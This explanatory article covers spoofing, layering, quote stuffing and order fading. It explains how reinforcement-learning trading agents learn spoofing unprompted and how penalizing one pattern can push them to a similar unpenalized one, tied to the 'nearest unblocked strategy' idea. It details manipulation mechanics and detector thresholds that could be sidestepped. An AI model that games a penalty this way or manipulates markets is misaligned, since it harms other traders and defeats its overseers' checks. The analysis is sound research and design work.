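# Why penalizing one form of order-book manipulation can lead trading algorithms to another

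## What is an order-book pattern, and how is it penalized in training?

Most financial exchanges match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, a record of unfilled orders to buy and sell, sorted by price. Many traders watch the book to guess where the price will go next. Another trader can exploit this by entering orders that give a false picture of supply and demand. In spoofing, a trader places orders intending to cancel them before they execute, usually to move the price.

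Algorithms place many of the orders on modern exchanges, and a developer can train one by rewarding it for profit instead of programming each move. If spoofing is profitable, the algorithm may learn to do it without being told to. The developer can then subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the algorithm's orders match a description of spoofing. But an algorithm that can still profit from misleading other traders may learn a similar strategy that the description doesn't cover.

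Brokers have begun to give AI agents access to the market. In September 2026, the American broker Robinhood announced agents inside its app that will trade for customers around the clock (Robinhood, 2026). *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that eToro, Public and Coinbase let customers connect their own agents. Robinhood's help page for customers who connect an outside agent, *Trading with your agent*, lists tools for placing and cancelling stock orders, and spoofing requires little more than these two actions.

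### The limit order book

A limit order states a quantity and the worst price that the trader will accept. If someone on the other side already accepts that price, the exchange executes the order at once. Otherwise the order waits in the book, behind any earlier orders at the same price. Here is a small invented book for one share, with three prices on each side:

| Side | Price (dollars) | Shares waiting |
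|---|---|---|
| Sell | 10.03 | 500 |
| Sell | 10.02 | 400 |
| Sell | 10.01 | 300 |
| Buy | 10.00 | 300 |
| Buy | 9.99 | 400 |
| Buy | 9.98 | 500 |

The best bid is the highest price any buyer offers, here 10.00, and the best ask is the lowest price any seller asks, here 10.01. The spread is the gap between them. The tick, the smallest step by which a price can change, is one cent in this market, so the spread is one tick.

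A market order has no price limit and executes immediately against the best orders available. A market order to buy 500 shares gets 300 at 10.01 and the other 200 at 10.02, after which the best ask is 10.02. A limit order can do the same if its price is high enough for a buyer or low enough for a seller. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) works through a sample book for Microsoft shares in which a trader offers to buy 2,000 shares at up to 24.08 dollars. The order takes 1,700 shares at three prices set by the sellers already waiting, and the remaining 300 shares stay in the book as the new best bid.

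Displayed depth is the quantity that other traders can see waiting at each price. *Limit Order Books* (2010), a survey of the field, defines one side's depth profile as the set of all its prices, each paired with the quantity waiting there. For the buy side above, the pairs are (10.00, 300), (9.99, 400) and (9.98, 500). Traders compare the buy and sell profiles because much more depth on the buy side suggests that the price is about to rise.

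Some orders never appear in these profiles. Many exchanges let traders hide all or part of an order. Someone selling a very large quantity has good reason to do so, since buyers who saw the order would lower their bids. *Survival Models for the Duration of Bid-Ask Spread Deviations* (2014) describes an exchange that keeps both a visible book and a hidden one, and routes each order by its type and size. There may therefore be several thousand hidden shares for sale behind the 300 shown at 10.01.

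Traders can also cancel an order at any time before it executes. In the four weeks of order data used in *Fill Probabilities in a Limit Order Book with State-Dependent Stochastic Order Flows* (2024), traders cancelled about 99.9 per cent of limit orders. Most of these cancellations can be explained without manipulation. An algorithm that wants to stay at the best price must cancel its order and enter a new one each time the price moves. *Survival Models* lists this as one source of heavy cancellation, along with the search for liquidity that the book does not show. A rule that treated cancellation alone as a sign of manipulation would flag nearly every trader.

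### A spoofing episode

Suppose a trader owns 300 of these shares and wants to sell them for more than the 10.00 buyers are offering. The trader enters an order to buy 1,200 shares at 9.99 without intending to buy any. The buy side of the book now shows 2,400 shares against 1,200 on the sell side.

Other traders, or their algorithms, mistake the display for real demand. Some raise their bids to avoid missing the rise, while sellers withdraw their offers and ask for more. Economists use the term "price response" for how far other traders move the price in reaction to orders they see or trades that occur. Suppose the best bid rises two ticks, to 10.02. The trader sells the 300 shares at that price and then cancels the order for 1,200. With the false demand gone, the price falls back to where it started. The sale brings in 3,006 dollars, compared with 3,000 for an honest sale at the outset.

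Six dollars is very little, but an algorithm can repeat the sequence all day and with much larger orders. Wang and Wellman (2017), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, recount the case of Navinder Singh Sarao, whom the US Department of Justice charged in 2015. He allegedly used a program to place orders worth about 200 million dollars on a falling market, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling. (The charges concerned his trading before the "Flash Crash" of May 2010; later analysis has cast doubt on how far he caused it.)

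The people who bought at 10.02 lose directly, because they could have bought the same shares for 10.01 just before and can sell them for only 10.00 just after. Market makers, who quote prices to buy and to sell at the same time and earn the difference, may well be among them, since they adjust their quotes to the orders in the book.

Spoofing also causes a more diffuse loss, which Wang and Wellman tried to measure in a simulated market. Their traders could choose between strategies that ignore the order book and strategies that use recent orders to estimate how likely a given bid or offer is to be filled. In most of the markets without a spoofer, traders did well to use the book, and prices became more accurate as a result. Wang and Wellman then added a spoofer that kept a large buy order one tick below the best bid. Prices rose as the spoofer intended, provided that enough traders were using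 the book, since spoofing can't mislead a trader who ignores it. When the other traders could change strategies in response, fewer of them used the book, and the total gain from trade generally fell. Some kept using it because they still did better that way, so the market remained vulnerable to spoofing.

Spoofing is less risky in the model than on a real exchange. The model's spoofer reacts infinitely fast, so nobody ever executes the false order. A real spoofer risks a large seller filling all 1,200 shares.

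### Reward, penalty and hard constraint

Reinforcement learning trains an algorithm, usually called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state. For a trading agent, the state might consist of the best prices, the displayed depth on each side, and its own cash, shares and open orders. The agent then picks an action, such as placing an order at a given size and price, cancelling one, or waiting. After acting, it receives a number called the reward, which for a trading agent is normally the change in its wealth. Over many simulated sessions, training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that links states to actions, so that the agent more often makes choices that led to a higher total reward.

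Although spoofing is not explicitly part of this procedure, training will tend to reinforce it in a market where others respond to displayed depth, because the sequence of display, sale and cancellation makes more money than a plain sale. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), in *Learning Unfair Trading*, used this framework to study what encourages a trader to manipulate. Byrd (2023), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, put a simple profit-maximizing agent into a simulated market and found that it discovered spoofing by itself.

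A developer who wants to prevent this can change the reward to

reward = change in wealth − λ × m

where m is 1 when the agent's conduct matches the described pattern and 0 when it does not, and λ (lambda) is the size of the penalty. A trained model can supply m in place of a written rule. Byrd took that route: he first taught a recognizer to pick out spoofing sequences and then used it to shape the agent's reward.

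A penalty of this kind deters spoofing only if the average deduction exceeds the extra profit from spoofing. Suppose that an honest policy earns 10 dollars a session, that spoofing earns 16, and that the recognizer catches half of the sessions with spoofing in them. Spoofing then earns 16 − λ/2 dollars on average after the penalty, so the agent will keep spoofing unless λ exceeds 12 dollars. The necessary λ also depends on the market. A stronger price response makes spoofing more profitable, so a penalty that was large enough in one simulation may be too small in another.

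A hard constraint removes the option altogether, however profitable it would be. It is often implemented as a check between the agent and the exchange. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) call this check a gate in *TradeGauntlet*, a simulator for testing such controls. They distinguish it from a detector, a rule or trained model that scores a sequence of orders for likely manipulation after the agent has sent them. One of their gates rejects any limit order larger than twice the usual depth at the best prices. In the example above that depth is 300 shares, so this gate would have stopped the order for 1,200 before it reached the book.

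A detector can take into account the cancellation that completes a spoof, but a gate has to accept or reject the order before any cancellation happens. The gate's decision must therefore rest on what is known when the order arrives, mainly its size and price and the account's other orders in the book. This will block some honest orders. For example, a pension fund that wants 1,200 shares at 9.99 cannot bid for them in a single order. A penalty is less strict, because an agent with a good enough reason can accept the deduction and trade anyway. Raising λ makes the penalty act more like a constraint, but only for conduct that sets m to 1. Neither a gate nor a penalty affects conduct that its designer left out of the description.

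### A pattern as a set of measurements

The penalty's effect thus depends on how the developer defines m. Byrd describes conduct such as spoofing as having examples "but no programmable definition", and a computer needs a definition, or at least a model fitted to examples. Either is built from the stream of orders, trades and cancellations. An order-book pattern is a recognizable sequence in that stream.

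Nandi and colleagues define their simplest spoofing pattern by five conditions on a cancelled order. The order must be at least three times the usual depth at the best prices. When the trader enters it, it must be no more than three ticks from the best price on its own side. The trader must cancel it within 180 seconds. Less than a tenth of it must have executed. Between entry and cancellation, the same account must also trade on the other side of the book. The invented episode meets all five conditions if the trader cancels within three minutes. The order for 1,200 shares is four times the depth of 300, it stood one tick behind the best bid, none of it was filled, and the trader sold 300 shares while it was on display.

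No single condition is enough to identify manipulation, because market makers place orders near the best price, cancel them quickly, and trade on both sides as part of their normal business. Only the combination is suspicious, and even then the cut-off points are a matter of choice. Nandi and colleagues state that their multiples and time windows are experimental and don't correspond to any regulator's threshold. They also needed further rules for layering, a version of spoofing with orders at several prices, where each order may be unremarkable by itself.

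Kularatnam and Stathaki (2024), in *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks*, rely more on a trained model. They treat spoofing as a sequence of states of the whole order book and feed their model the prices and quantities at up to 30 levels from the top, so they don't have to choose five features by hand. The input still consists of prices and quantities, though, and doesn't record the trader's intent.

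That omission matters because intent separates spoofing from an ordinary change of plan. The US Congress outlawed spoofing in 2010, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator of futures markets, treats the intent to cancel before execution as material. Nandi and colleagues note this when explaining why their patterns cannot settle the legal question. A second trader might enter the same order for 1,200 shares at 9.99 and sincerely hope to buy. If the price then rose to 10.02, this trader might give up on buying, sell 300 already-owned shares at the new price, and then cancel the order. The two traders' records would be identical, with m equal to 1 in both cases, but only the first trader would have spoofed. The opposite error is also possible, because a trader who intends to mislead the market may do so with orders that fail one of the five conditions.

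For a penalized agent, the second error is the important one. The nearest unblocked strategy is the option most like the penalized one that still serves the same goal and escapes the penalty. "Unblocked" means only that the reward does not penalize the strategy. It may still be spoofing by any legal standard, in a form that the developer's measurements miss. It may also be conduct whose legal status is different or less certain. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues modelled spoofing together with pinging, the sending of small orders to discover large ones that the book does not show. They observe that the two share the same basic idea of manipulation but differ in their legal background. The reward formula has no term for this difference. If an agent moves from one to the other, the formula counts its wealth as before, with m at 0.

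## Why would a penalty lead to a similar strategy instead of honest trading?

A developer who penalizes spoofing wants the agent to trade honestly, but the penalty leaves other options open too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, described the general problem in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, many of them on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend.

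### Patching a goal

Yudkowsky imagines an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Its programmers then make it more capable, and it starts planning to give people heroin. They catch the plan in time and add a 100-point penalty to the AI's score for giving anyone heroin.

Heroin is now a poor option, but other drugs also produce happiness, so the AI turns to cocaine. When the programmers penalize every prohibited drug, the AI considers inventing a new one. The programmers then find a description that covers forcible drugging in general, so the AI plans to build a separate machine to do it, and later to pay humans to do it. After another patch, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. The programmers penalize that too, and the AI goes back to the garbage.

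At this point in the story, the AI has only run out of better options for now, though the programmers might well conclude that their patches have worked. When it becomes even more capable, it notices that it could alter human brains to produce extreme quantities of their own opiates. By then the programmers can no longer change its goal against its will.

Yudkowsky also describes the pattern in symbols. In round i, the AI has a goal Uᵢ, and Xᵢ is the option that serves it best. The programmers dislike Xᵢ and add a penalty Pᵢ to exclude it, which gives the new goal Uᵢ₊₁. The penalty seems to work until the AI's options expand. The new best option, Xᵢ₊₁, is then very similar to Xᵢ but differs just enough to avoid Pᵢ.

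He expects this to happen under three conditions. First, the AI must be searching for whatever serves its goal, so it may find another route when the programmers block one. Second, the domain must be too rich for the programmers to be sure they have described every relevant alternative. In tic-tac-toe, they could forbid the center square and check that none of the other eight is almost equivalent to it, but nobody can do this for every way of drugging a person. Third, the programmers must lack an exact definition of what they value. Chess is also too complicated for anyone to list all the good moves, but winning has an exact definition, so the programmers of a chess program don't need an endless series of patches.

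A trading agent can meet all three conditions. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the reward. To see how rich the agent's options can be, suppose it can place an order in one of five sizes at any of ten prices on either side of the book, or wait. That gives it 101 choices at each step and about 10^120 possible sequences over 60 steps, before counting cancellations. One description can cover a great many sequences, but the developer can't check how much each sequence outside it would earn.

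The third precondition is less obvious, because profit has an exact definition. But honest profit has none, because order data doesn't record the intent that separates spoofing from a change of plan, as the example of the two traders with identical records showed.

Yudkowsky finds some support for the argument in how people behave. After a ban on a lucrative practice, people often switch to a similar one that barely complies with the letter of the law. He concedes that people obeying the law are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms, so this is at most a hint about what a trained agent would do.

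Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the concern was sensible, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximize a goal minus an ad hoc penalty, "because that looks totally doomed". In his view, the penalty is one more rough stand-in for what people care about, and if they can't define what they want, they need a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition at all. Yudkowsky suspected that they really disagreed about whether advanced AI systems would search a rich set of options for the best one. He expected them to, even in the designs Christiano favored, in which an AI takes the actions its overseer would approve of.

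Christiano was writing about advanced AI, but people have already built such systems for trading. Byrd's agent maximized profit minus a penalty for conduct that resembled spoofing. This design is tempting because profit is easy to measure and a penalty is easy to add, but Christiano's objection still applies. If a developer has to keep adding penalties, profit was probably the wrong thing to maximize. Yudkowsky recommends letting an AI choose only from approved strategies, instead of from every conceivable strategy that isn't on a blacklist. For a trading agent, this would mean a list of permitted ways to trade, which would exclude any honest strategy that nobody thought to include.

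### A worked example

In Yudkowsky's story, substitutes for heroin appeal to the AI because they also produce happiness. Spoofing and many of its substitutes earn reward through the way prices respond to displayed orders. Adding a penalty changes the agent's reward but not the market, so other traders keep reacting to those orders.

Let a strategy's gain, G, be its average profit per session before any penalty, minus that of the best honest strategy, so the best honest strategy has a gain of 0. Suppose spoofing with one large order has a gain of $180, and layering, which spreads false orders over several prices, has a gain of $70. A single small false order has a gain of −$5 because it earns $15 by moving the price slightly but loses $20 to fees and unwanted fills.

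| Strategy | No penalty | Penalty on large false orders | Penalty on layering as well | Second market added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest trading | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One large false order | 180 | −320 | −320 | −320 |
| Layering | 70 | 70 | −430 | −430 |
| One small false order | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| False order in a second market | – | – | – | 25 |

Without a penalty, the agent spoofs with the large order. The developer then subtracts 500 dollars each time the agent does this, using a detector that never misses. The large order now scores −320, so the agent switches to layering, which still scores 70. Once the developer penalizes layering by 500 dollars too, the best remaining manipulation is the small false order at −5, and honest trading scores higher.

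Then the developer connects the agent to a second market, for a fund that holds the same shares. Orders displayed in the fund's book also influence the price of the shares, and the agent can earn 25 dollars more by placing false orders there than by trading honestly. Neither penalty applies, because both cover only false orders placed in the same book as the real trade. The agent therefore goes back to manipulation, even though nobody has weakened the penalties.

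A real detector will miss some cases. If it catches a share p of the sessions with a large false order, this strategy scores 180 − 500p on average. That is worse than layering once p exceeds 0.22, but worse than honest trading only once p exceeds 0.36. A penalty can therefore push the agent into layering even when it is too weak to make spoofing unprofitable. The detector's alarms would stop, and the developer could easily mistake this for honest trading.

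The example also shows what a developer would need from a list of prohibited patterns. The list is closed if no manipulative strategy outside it pays better than the best honest one:

G(s) ≤ 0 for every manipulative strategy s that the agent could use and the list does not cover.

The penalties must also be large enough to make the strategies on the list unprofitable. A closed list can be much shorter than a complete catalogue of manipulation because it can leave out every strategy that loses money. The list above can omit the small false order, for example, because its payoff is −5.

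But the condition holds only for a particular agent in a particular market. A new action, a stronger price response, or a fall in the profits from honest trading can break it, since G measures the difference between the profits from manipulation and those from honest trading. Raising the penalty from 500 dollars to 5,000 would not restore it. The developer also can't confirm the condition by watching the agent trade honestly for a month, because training may not have found the profitable strategy yet. Proving it would require a model of how the other traders respond.

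### What "nearest" means

An agent that maximizes the reward formula takes the option with the highest remaining score. The formula contains no measure of similarity, so the replacement need not resemble the blocked strategy, although the word "nearest" suggests that it will. Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* also describes a strategy as close as possible to the banned one. In the example, the agent chose layering only because nothing else scored more than 70. If the second market had been open from the start and a false order there had gained 90 dollars, the agent would have gone there first.

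It is still reasonable to guess first that the new strategy will resemble the penalized one. Profit seldom drops sharply at the cut-off a developer sets, so conduct just outside the penalty's definition will often earn nearly as much as conduct just inside it. Training also usually changes a policy in small steps, so an agent that already spoofs when the penalty is introduced will probably find a variation on spoofing before it finds anything else. An agent trained with the penalty from the beginning doesn't start from spoofing, so there is less reason to expect its strategy to look like spoofing.

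Strategies can also have little in common except how they profit. In Yudkowsky's story, cocaine resembles heroin in most respects, but an advertising campaign shares only its intended result with an injection.

*Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025) examines when a market maker's learning algorithm will manipulate the order book. In the model, manipulation helps the market maker return to the number of shares it wants to hold and makes it more likely to both buy and sell with limit orders. García Arenas treats spoofing as the special case in which the market maker prefers that the misleading orders go unfilled. Using Nasdaq data, he concluded that algorithms will learn to manipulate that exchange's order book.

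His wider category includes cases that a description based on cancellation doesn't cover. Nandi and colleagues set five conditions for spoofing, one of which is that less than a tenth of the suspicious order has executed. A market maker that misleads others with an order and is content to have it filled would fail this condition, even though it profits from the same price response. A developer who looks only for near-copies of the last strategy will miss such cases, so it makes more sense to ask how else the agent could use the price response.

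### How far displayed orders move real prices

The gains of 180 and 70 dollars were invented, and how large they would be in practice depends mainly on the price response.

Much of this response can come from traders who compare the two sides of the book. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) includes a simulation of a large sell order at the best ask. The price fell much further when the market included traders who react to an imbalance, because they also placed sell orders.

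Evidence from real markets is less direct because nobody can observe what the price would have done without a given order. *Optimal Execution with Passive Market Impact* (Barzykin, Boyce and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which new limit orders and cancellations, as well as trades, helped explain price changes over short intervals.

In *Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling*, Linna, Baltakys and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on order data from seven Nasdaq stocks to predict whether the price would rise or fall over the next 100 messages to the book. They then added invented messages to the end of real sequences and measured the change in the forecast, on a scale where −1 is a certain fall and 1 a certain rise. Trades changed it most, by up to about 0.13. New orders that stayed in the book changed it less, in the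 direction a spoofer would want. Removing some of the orders waiting at the best price changed it by about 0.04, so a trader may be able to tilt the book by removing orders as well as by adding them.

When Linna and colleagues added an order and immediately deleted it, the model's forecast hardly changed. A false order thus seems to have little influence once it is gone, so a spoofer has to trade while the order is still on display and someone could still fill it. These results are changes in a model's predictions, and Linna and colleagues don't claim to have identified a causal effect. But they also compared the predictions with 9.8 million real events, and the model's ranking of the kinds of event almost exactly matched the ranking by later price movements.

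The most specific estimate of how many ticks the price moves in response to posted orders comes from Hafsi, Lillo and Szymanski (2026), in *Calibration of Passive Market Impact with a Queue-Sensitive Propagator Model*. They fitted a model to data on E-mini S&P 500 futures, heavily traded contracts on an American share index. In their simulation, a trader who posted 100 standardized units of sell orders over 50 seconds lowered the price by about 6 per cent of a tick. The same volume in market orders moved it 22 times as far. A spoofer in this market would be very optimistic to expect the two-tick rise that one order for 1,200 shares produced in the invented episode.

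The figure of 6 per cent is uncertain, mainly because, according to Hafsi and colleagues, it depends on how quickly the book returns to its usual depth after someone adds to it. Another way of fitting the same data gave a much faster rate, and with that rate the effect almost vanished, at about a tenth of one per cent of a tick. On the other hand, their model leaves out some of the traders a spoofer relies on. In the model, displayed depth changes how far each market order moves the price but not how many market orders arrive. Wang and Wellman's simulated traders adjusted their own orders based on what was displayed in the book, and a spoofer facing such traders could probably expect a larger response.

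Hafsi and colleagues also found that posted orders moved the price about 2.2 times as far in sessions with a thin book as in sessions with a thick one. That difference is enough to make the small false order profitable in the worked example, even without the second market. The order brought in 15 dollars from the price response and cost 20. If the response were 2.2 times as strong and the costs stayed the same, it would bring in 33 dollars, which is 13 more than it cost, and so would beat honest trading by that amount. A developer who tested the list only in sessions with a thick book would not see this. Hafsi and colleagues note that posting and cancelling orders may make manipulation possible in their model, and they leave open what conditions would rule it out.

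A spoofer's gain also depends on how far the false order is from the best price, because a more distant order is less likely to fill. Barzykin and colleagues model the chance of a fill as proportional to e^(−kδ) and the order's effect on the price as proportional to e^(−ℓδ), where δ is the order's distance in ticks from the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask. In their Nasdaq data, ℓ was very small compared with k, so the risk of a fill fell much faster with distance than the effect on the price did. A description of spoofing restricted to orders near the best price might therefore omit profitable strategies. The estimates are averages over many orders and may not hold for a single one. In currency markets, the price effect faded more noticeably with distance.

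*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) combines these considerations to estimate when spoofing would be profitable, using order data for the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ether from the exchange Coinbase. Fabre and Challet trained a neural network to predict the probabilities of different price movements from the size of new limit orders and their distance from the best price. They found that a model without the distance describes the data poorly. They then used the predictions to calculate a spoofer's expected gain, weighing a better price for the real trade against the cost if someone fills the false order.

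When Fabre and Challet applied the calculation to orders from 2024, they found that 31 per cent of large orders could have spoofed the market, meaning that the modelled gain from spoofing was positive. This doesn't show that the traders intended to cancel, because an honest investor's large order can move the price just as far. The figure also depends on a network trained on a single week in 2022, and the market's response to orders may have changed since. If the figure is roughly right, spoofing would have been profitable for only a substantial minority of large orders, so an agent could learn to place false orders only when they are profitable. Fabre and Challet also study how the price of one cryptocurrency responds to orders for another. An agent could still exploit that response if the penalty covered only one order book.

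## How do quote stuffing and order fading work?

A spoofer profits when other traders react to a false order as if it were real. Quote stuffing and order fading can also make money, but they depend less on this reaction. In quote stuffing, a trader slows or confuses other traders or the exchange by sending and cancelling large numbers of orders. In order fading, a trader withdraws displayed orders as soon as someone tries to trade with them, so nobody can use the visible depth. Both strategies consist of placing and cancelling orders, which an agent that has learned to spoof can already do.

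### How message traffic creates delay

Every order and cancellation reaches the exchange as a message. The exchange's computers process the messages and publish each change to the book, and anyone who follows the book has to process those changes too. When messages arrive faster than a computer can process them, they wait in a queue, and the computer's market data goes out of date.

Suppose a market maker's computer needs ten microseconds (millionths of a second) to process each message. A burst of 500 orders and 500 cancellations puts it ten milliseconds behind. If buyers on another exchange raise their bids to 10.03 dollars in that time, the market maker would normally cancel its offer to sell 300 shares at 10.01, but its computer hasn't processed the new bids yet. A trader with current information can buy the 300 shares at 10.01 and sell them at 10.03, for a profit of six dollars. The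 trader who sent the burst is well placed to do this because they know when the delay will come.

*Quote Stuffing* (Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness, 2016) describes this advantage and a second one. The exchange that receives the burst may itself fall behind other exchanges, so the same share briefly has two prices.

American markets have a further weak point in the Securities Information Processor (SIP), a relatively slow feed that combines the best prices from all the exchanges. High-frequency firms, which trade within thousandths of a second, take data directly from each exchange and work out the best prices themselves. When the SIP falls behind, orders go to exchanges that no longer have the best price, according to *Quote Stuffing and Market Quality* (Gao and Mizrach, 2017).

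Traders can profit from such a delay even if nobody causes it on purpose. In January 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Citadel Securities $22.6 million over two algorithms that handled retail customers' orders. Gao and Mizrach write that the firm's strategy exploited differences between the SIP's prices and the more accurate direct feeds. The customers on the slower feed bore the cost. Quote stuffing likewise directly harms people who trade on old prices, including market makers. Market makers who expect such losses have reason to widen their spreads, which passes part of the cost on to everyone else.

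In both quote stuffing and spoofing, the trader cancels orders quickly and doesn't want them to execute. The simplest spoofing pattern of Nandi and colleagues would still miss most quote stuffing. That pattern requires an unusually large order, whereas Egginton and colleagues found that orders became smaller during bursts. It also requires a trade on the other side of the same book, but a trader who has slowed down one exchange may take the profit on another. A penalty on the number of cancellations would target quote stuffing more closely but would also penalize honest traders.

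### Bursts of cancellations in real markets

Egginton and colleagues found sudden spikes in quoting on American exchanges on every trading day of 2010, and more than 74 per cent of listed securities had at least one that year. During the spikes, trading costs and short-term volatility rose, while liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) fell.

Gao and Mizrach covered a longer period, using Nasdaq's order messages from 2008 to 2016. They counted a minute as quote stuffing if it met three conditions:

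- The number of high-frequency cancellations in a stock was at least 30 standard deviations above its average for the same minute over the previous 22 days.
- There were at least 500 such cancellations.
- Reuters carried no news about the stock that day, the day before or the day after.

Even under these strict conditions, they found an average of 917 events a day in 2011, the peak year, across 273 stocks and funds. From 2013 to 2016, events were about 30 per cent as frequent as in 2008.

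Gao and Mizrach compared the minute after each burst with the same minute on the previous day. The median spread on Nasdaq rose from 0.200 to 0.234 per cent of the share price. The range between the highest and lowest bid grew much more in the most volatile cases. Its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of events exceeded, rose from 0.43 to 1.11 per cent. Spreads and volatility also rose on three other exchanges.

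Trading volume also rose, even in 98 extreme events with more than 100,000 cancellations in a minute, which counts against the idea that a flood of messages blocks trading. High-frequency traders' share of the volume increased by about 20 percentage points at the 90th percentile. This is consistent with their profiting from the delay, but they may simply quote and trade more whenever a stock becomes active.

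The most direct test of the mechanism uses delays in the SIP feed, which Gao and Mizrach could measure from August 2015. They estimated that 268 high-frequency cancellations during a burst slowed the feed by one millisecond, the same delay as 80,210 messages of all kinds across the market. However, the link was statistically significant in only 11 to 15 per cent of events. Among stocks with more than five events in a day, it was significant in 30 per cent of cases in 2015 and 26 per cent in 2016.

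Part of the estimated effect may also come from the delay measure, which is the longest delay in each stock in each minute. A stock with more quotes has more chances to record a long delay. The evidence that bursts accompany worse trading conditions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they cause useful delays.

Gai, Yao and Ye used the structure of Nasdaq's data feed to look for quote stuffing. The blog post *Know Thy Model* (2014) explains and criticizes their method. Nasdaq divided its stocks among six channels by the first letter of the ticker symbol, with A and B on one channel, C and D on another, and so on. A trader who flooded a channel would slow down everyone following any stock on it. The researchers counted the messages for 2,377 stocks in each minute of 55 trading days in 2010. After removing the traffic explained by market-wide activity, they found that message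 counts for stocks on the same channel tended to rise and fall together. There is little other reason for message traffic to follow the alphabet, so they took this as evidence of quote stuffing.

*Know Thy Model* repeated the regression on invented data. When every stock's message count came from the same random distribution, no channel effect appeared. When a random selection of stocks each day became about ten times as busy, the regression produced channel effects about as large as the published ones, although the data contained no quote stuffing. The post's other objection is that the original count included orders that led to trades, which a quote stuffer would not send.

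The invented data may have made the result too easy to get. The number of busy stocks seems to have varied by channel from day to day, which alone would make stocks on a channel move together. Real stocks with the same first letter might not behave that way. The exercise shows that the regression can't distinguish quote stuffing from other causes of shared activity, but it doesn't show that another cause was present in 2010.

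None of these studies can determine why a trader sent a burst. Egginton and colleagues suggest that two algorithms could innocently cause one by responding to each other's quotes without ever settling. A software fault could leave a similar record, and so can news. Apple's shares had more than 100 bursts between 2008 and 2012, and Gao and Mizrach's news filter removed all of them. Gao and Mizrach also identified high-frequency activity by its speed, not by firm, so they can't tell whether the traders who cancelled the orders were the same ones who traded more afterwards.

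Most agents penalized for spoofing seem unlikely to turn to quote stuffing next. An agent that acts once a second would need almost nine minutes to place and cancel 268 orders, and messages sent that slowly would hardly delay anyone. An agent that sends its orders through a retail broker is very unlikely to be fast enough for quote stuffing.

Training also does little to steer an agent toward quote stuffing. Adding one false order to a layering scheme may move the price slightly and earn a slightly higher reward, but sending one extra message usually delays nobody, so an agent that learns in small steps gets no reward for extra messages until it happens to send a great many. In a simulator where messages never cause delay, it never gets that reward. Quote stuffing is more plausible for an agent that a high-frequency firm trains on a realistic model of exchange delays. This is an inference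 from how training works, not an experimental result.

### How displayed depth can disappear

Order fading also depends on speed, but for a different reason. Once a buyer's order reaches an exchange, sellers can no longer withdraw the offers waiting there. A seller who wants to withdraw in time needs a warning, which a trade on another exchange can provide.

Suppose the invented share trades on three exchanges. A market maker wants to sell 300 shares in total but offers 300 at 10.01 on each exchange, because it doesn't know where a buyer will appear. An investor who wants 900 shares sees 900 offered at 10.01 and sends an order to each exchange. The first order arrives a few milliseconds before the others. The market maker sells 300 shares and cancels its other two offers. The investor then has to buy the remaining 600 at 10.02 or more, which costs at least six dollars more than buying them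 at the displayed price.

The market maker gains because it sells sooner and can repeat the process more often. It also learns that someone is buying and may be able to offer more shares at a higher price. This mainly hurts investors whose orders reach the exchanges one after another. The extra offers do not hurt an investor who wants only 300 shares and may even help, since that investor can buy on any of the three exchanges.

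Whether the display was deceptive depends on what the market maker intended. In the example, it would have honored whichever offer a buyer reached first. Another trader might show the same 900 shares to make supply look heavy, intending to withdraw each offer before anyone could buy. A third might want to sell all 900 but change its mind after the first sale, because the purchase suggests the shares are worth more than it had thought. As with spoofing, the record of orders and cancellations could be the same in all three cases.

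Van Kervel (2012), in *Liquidity*, models why an honest market maker might cancel after a trade elsewhere. Some buyers know more than the market maker, so each purchase raises its estimate of the share's value. Let b be the increase for each share bought. In the model, order sizes follow an exponential distribution with mean φ, so an order known to exceed q shares has an expected size of q + φ. The last share in an offer of q shares is sold only to an order at least that large. The market maker should therefore expect its estimate to rise by

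b(q + φ)

when it sells that share. If the buyer has already taken Q shares on another exchange, the expected rise is

b(q + Q + φ).

Suppose b is 0.0008 cents, φ is 200 shares, and q and Q are both 300. The expected rise is 0.40 cents without the earlier purchase and 0.64 cents with it. An offer at 10.01 stands half a cent above the midpoint of 10.005, so selling the last share earns 0.10 cents on average without the earlier purchase and loses 0.14 cents with it. A market maker that sees the earlier purchase in time has a good reason to cancel, even if it placed the offer intending to honor it.

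Some investors use software that sends orders to several exchanges at effectively the same moment, which leaves the market maker no time to cancel. In van Kervel's model, market makers offer fewer duplicate shares when more investors can do this. The published version, van Kervel (2015), reports that the data support this prediction.

### Cancellations in the first milliseconds after a trade

A quick cancellation is weak evidence of fading, because traders often cancel when nobody has tried to trade with them. Hasbrouck and Saar (2009), in *Technology and liquidity provision*, studied 100 Nasdaq stocks on the INET electronic order book. Of the limit orders that couldn't execute on arrival, over a third were cancelled within two seconds. The study called these "fleeting orders" and found evidence that traders used them to follow a moving price and to search for hidden liquidity. *Fast and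 slow cancellations and trader behavior* gives another ordinary reason to cancel quickly: a trader who leaves an old price in the book after news arrives may lose money to someone who reacts faster.

Cancellations that follow a trade on another exchange are more informative. In the 2012 draft, van Kervel examined stocks from the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, that traded on the London Stock Exchange and four competitors in November 2009. He measured how the depth on each exchange changed after trades on the others. Within 100 milliseconds, a trade on one of the three busiest exchanges led to cancellations on competing exchanges equal to 38 to 85 per cent of the trade's size. After one second, the figure was 53 to 149 per cent. A purchase of 100 shares could therefore lead sellers to cancel offers for well over 100 shares on other exchanges.

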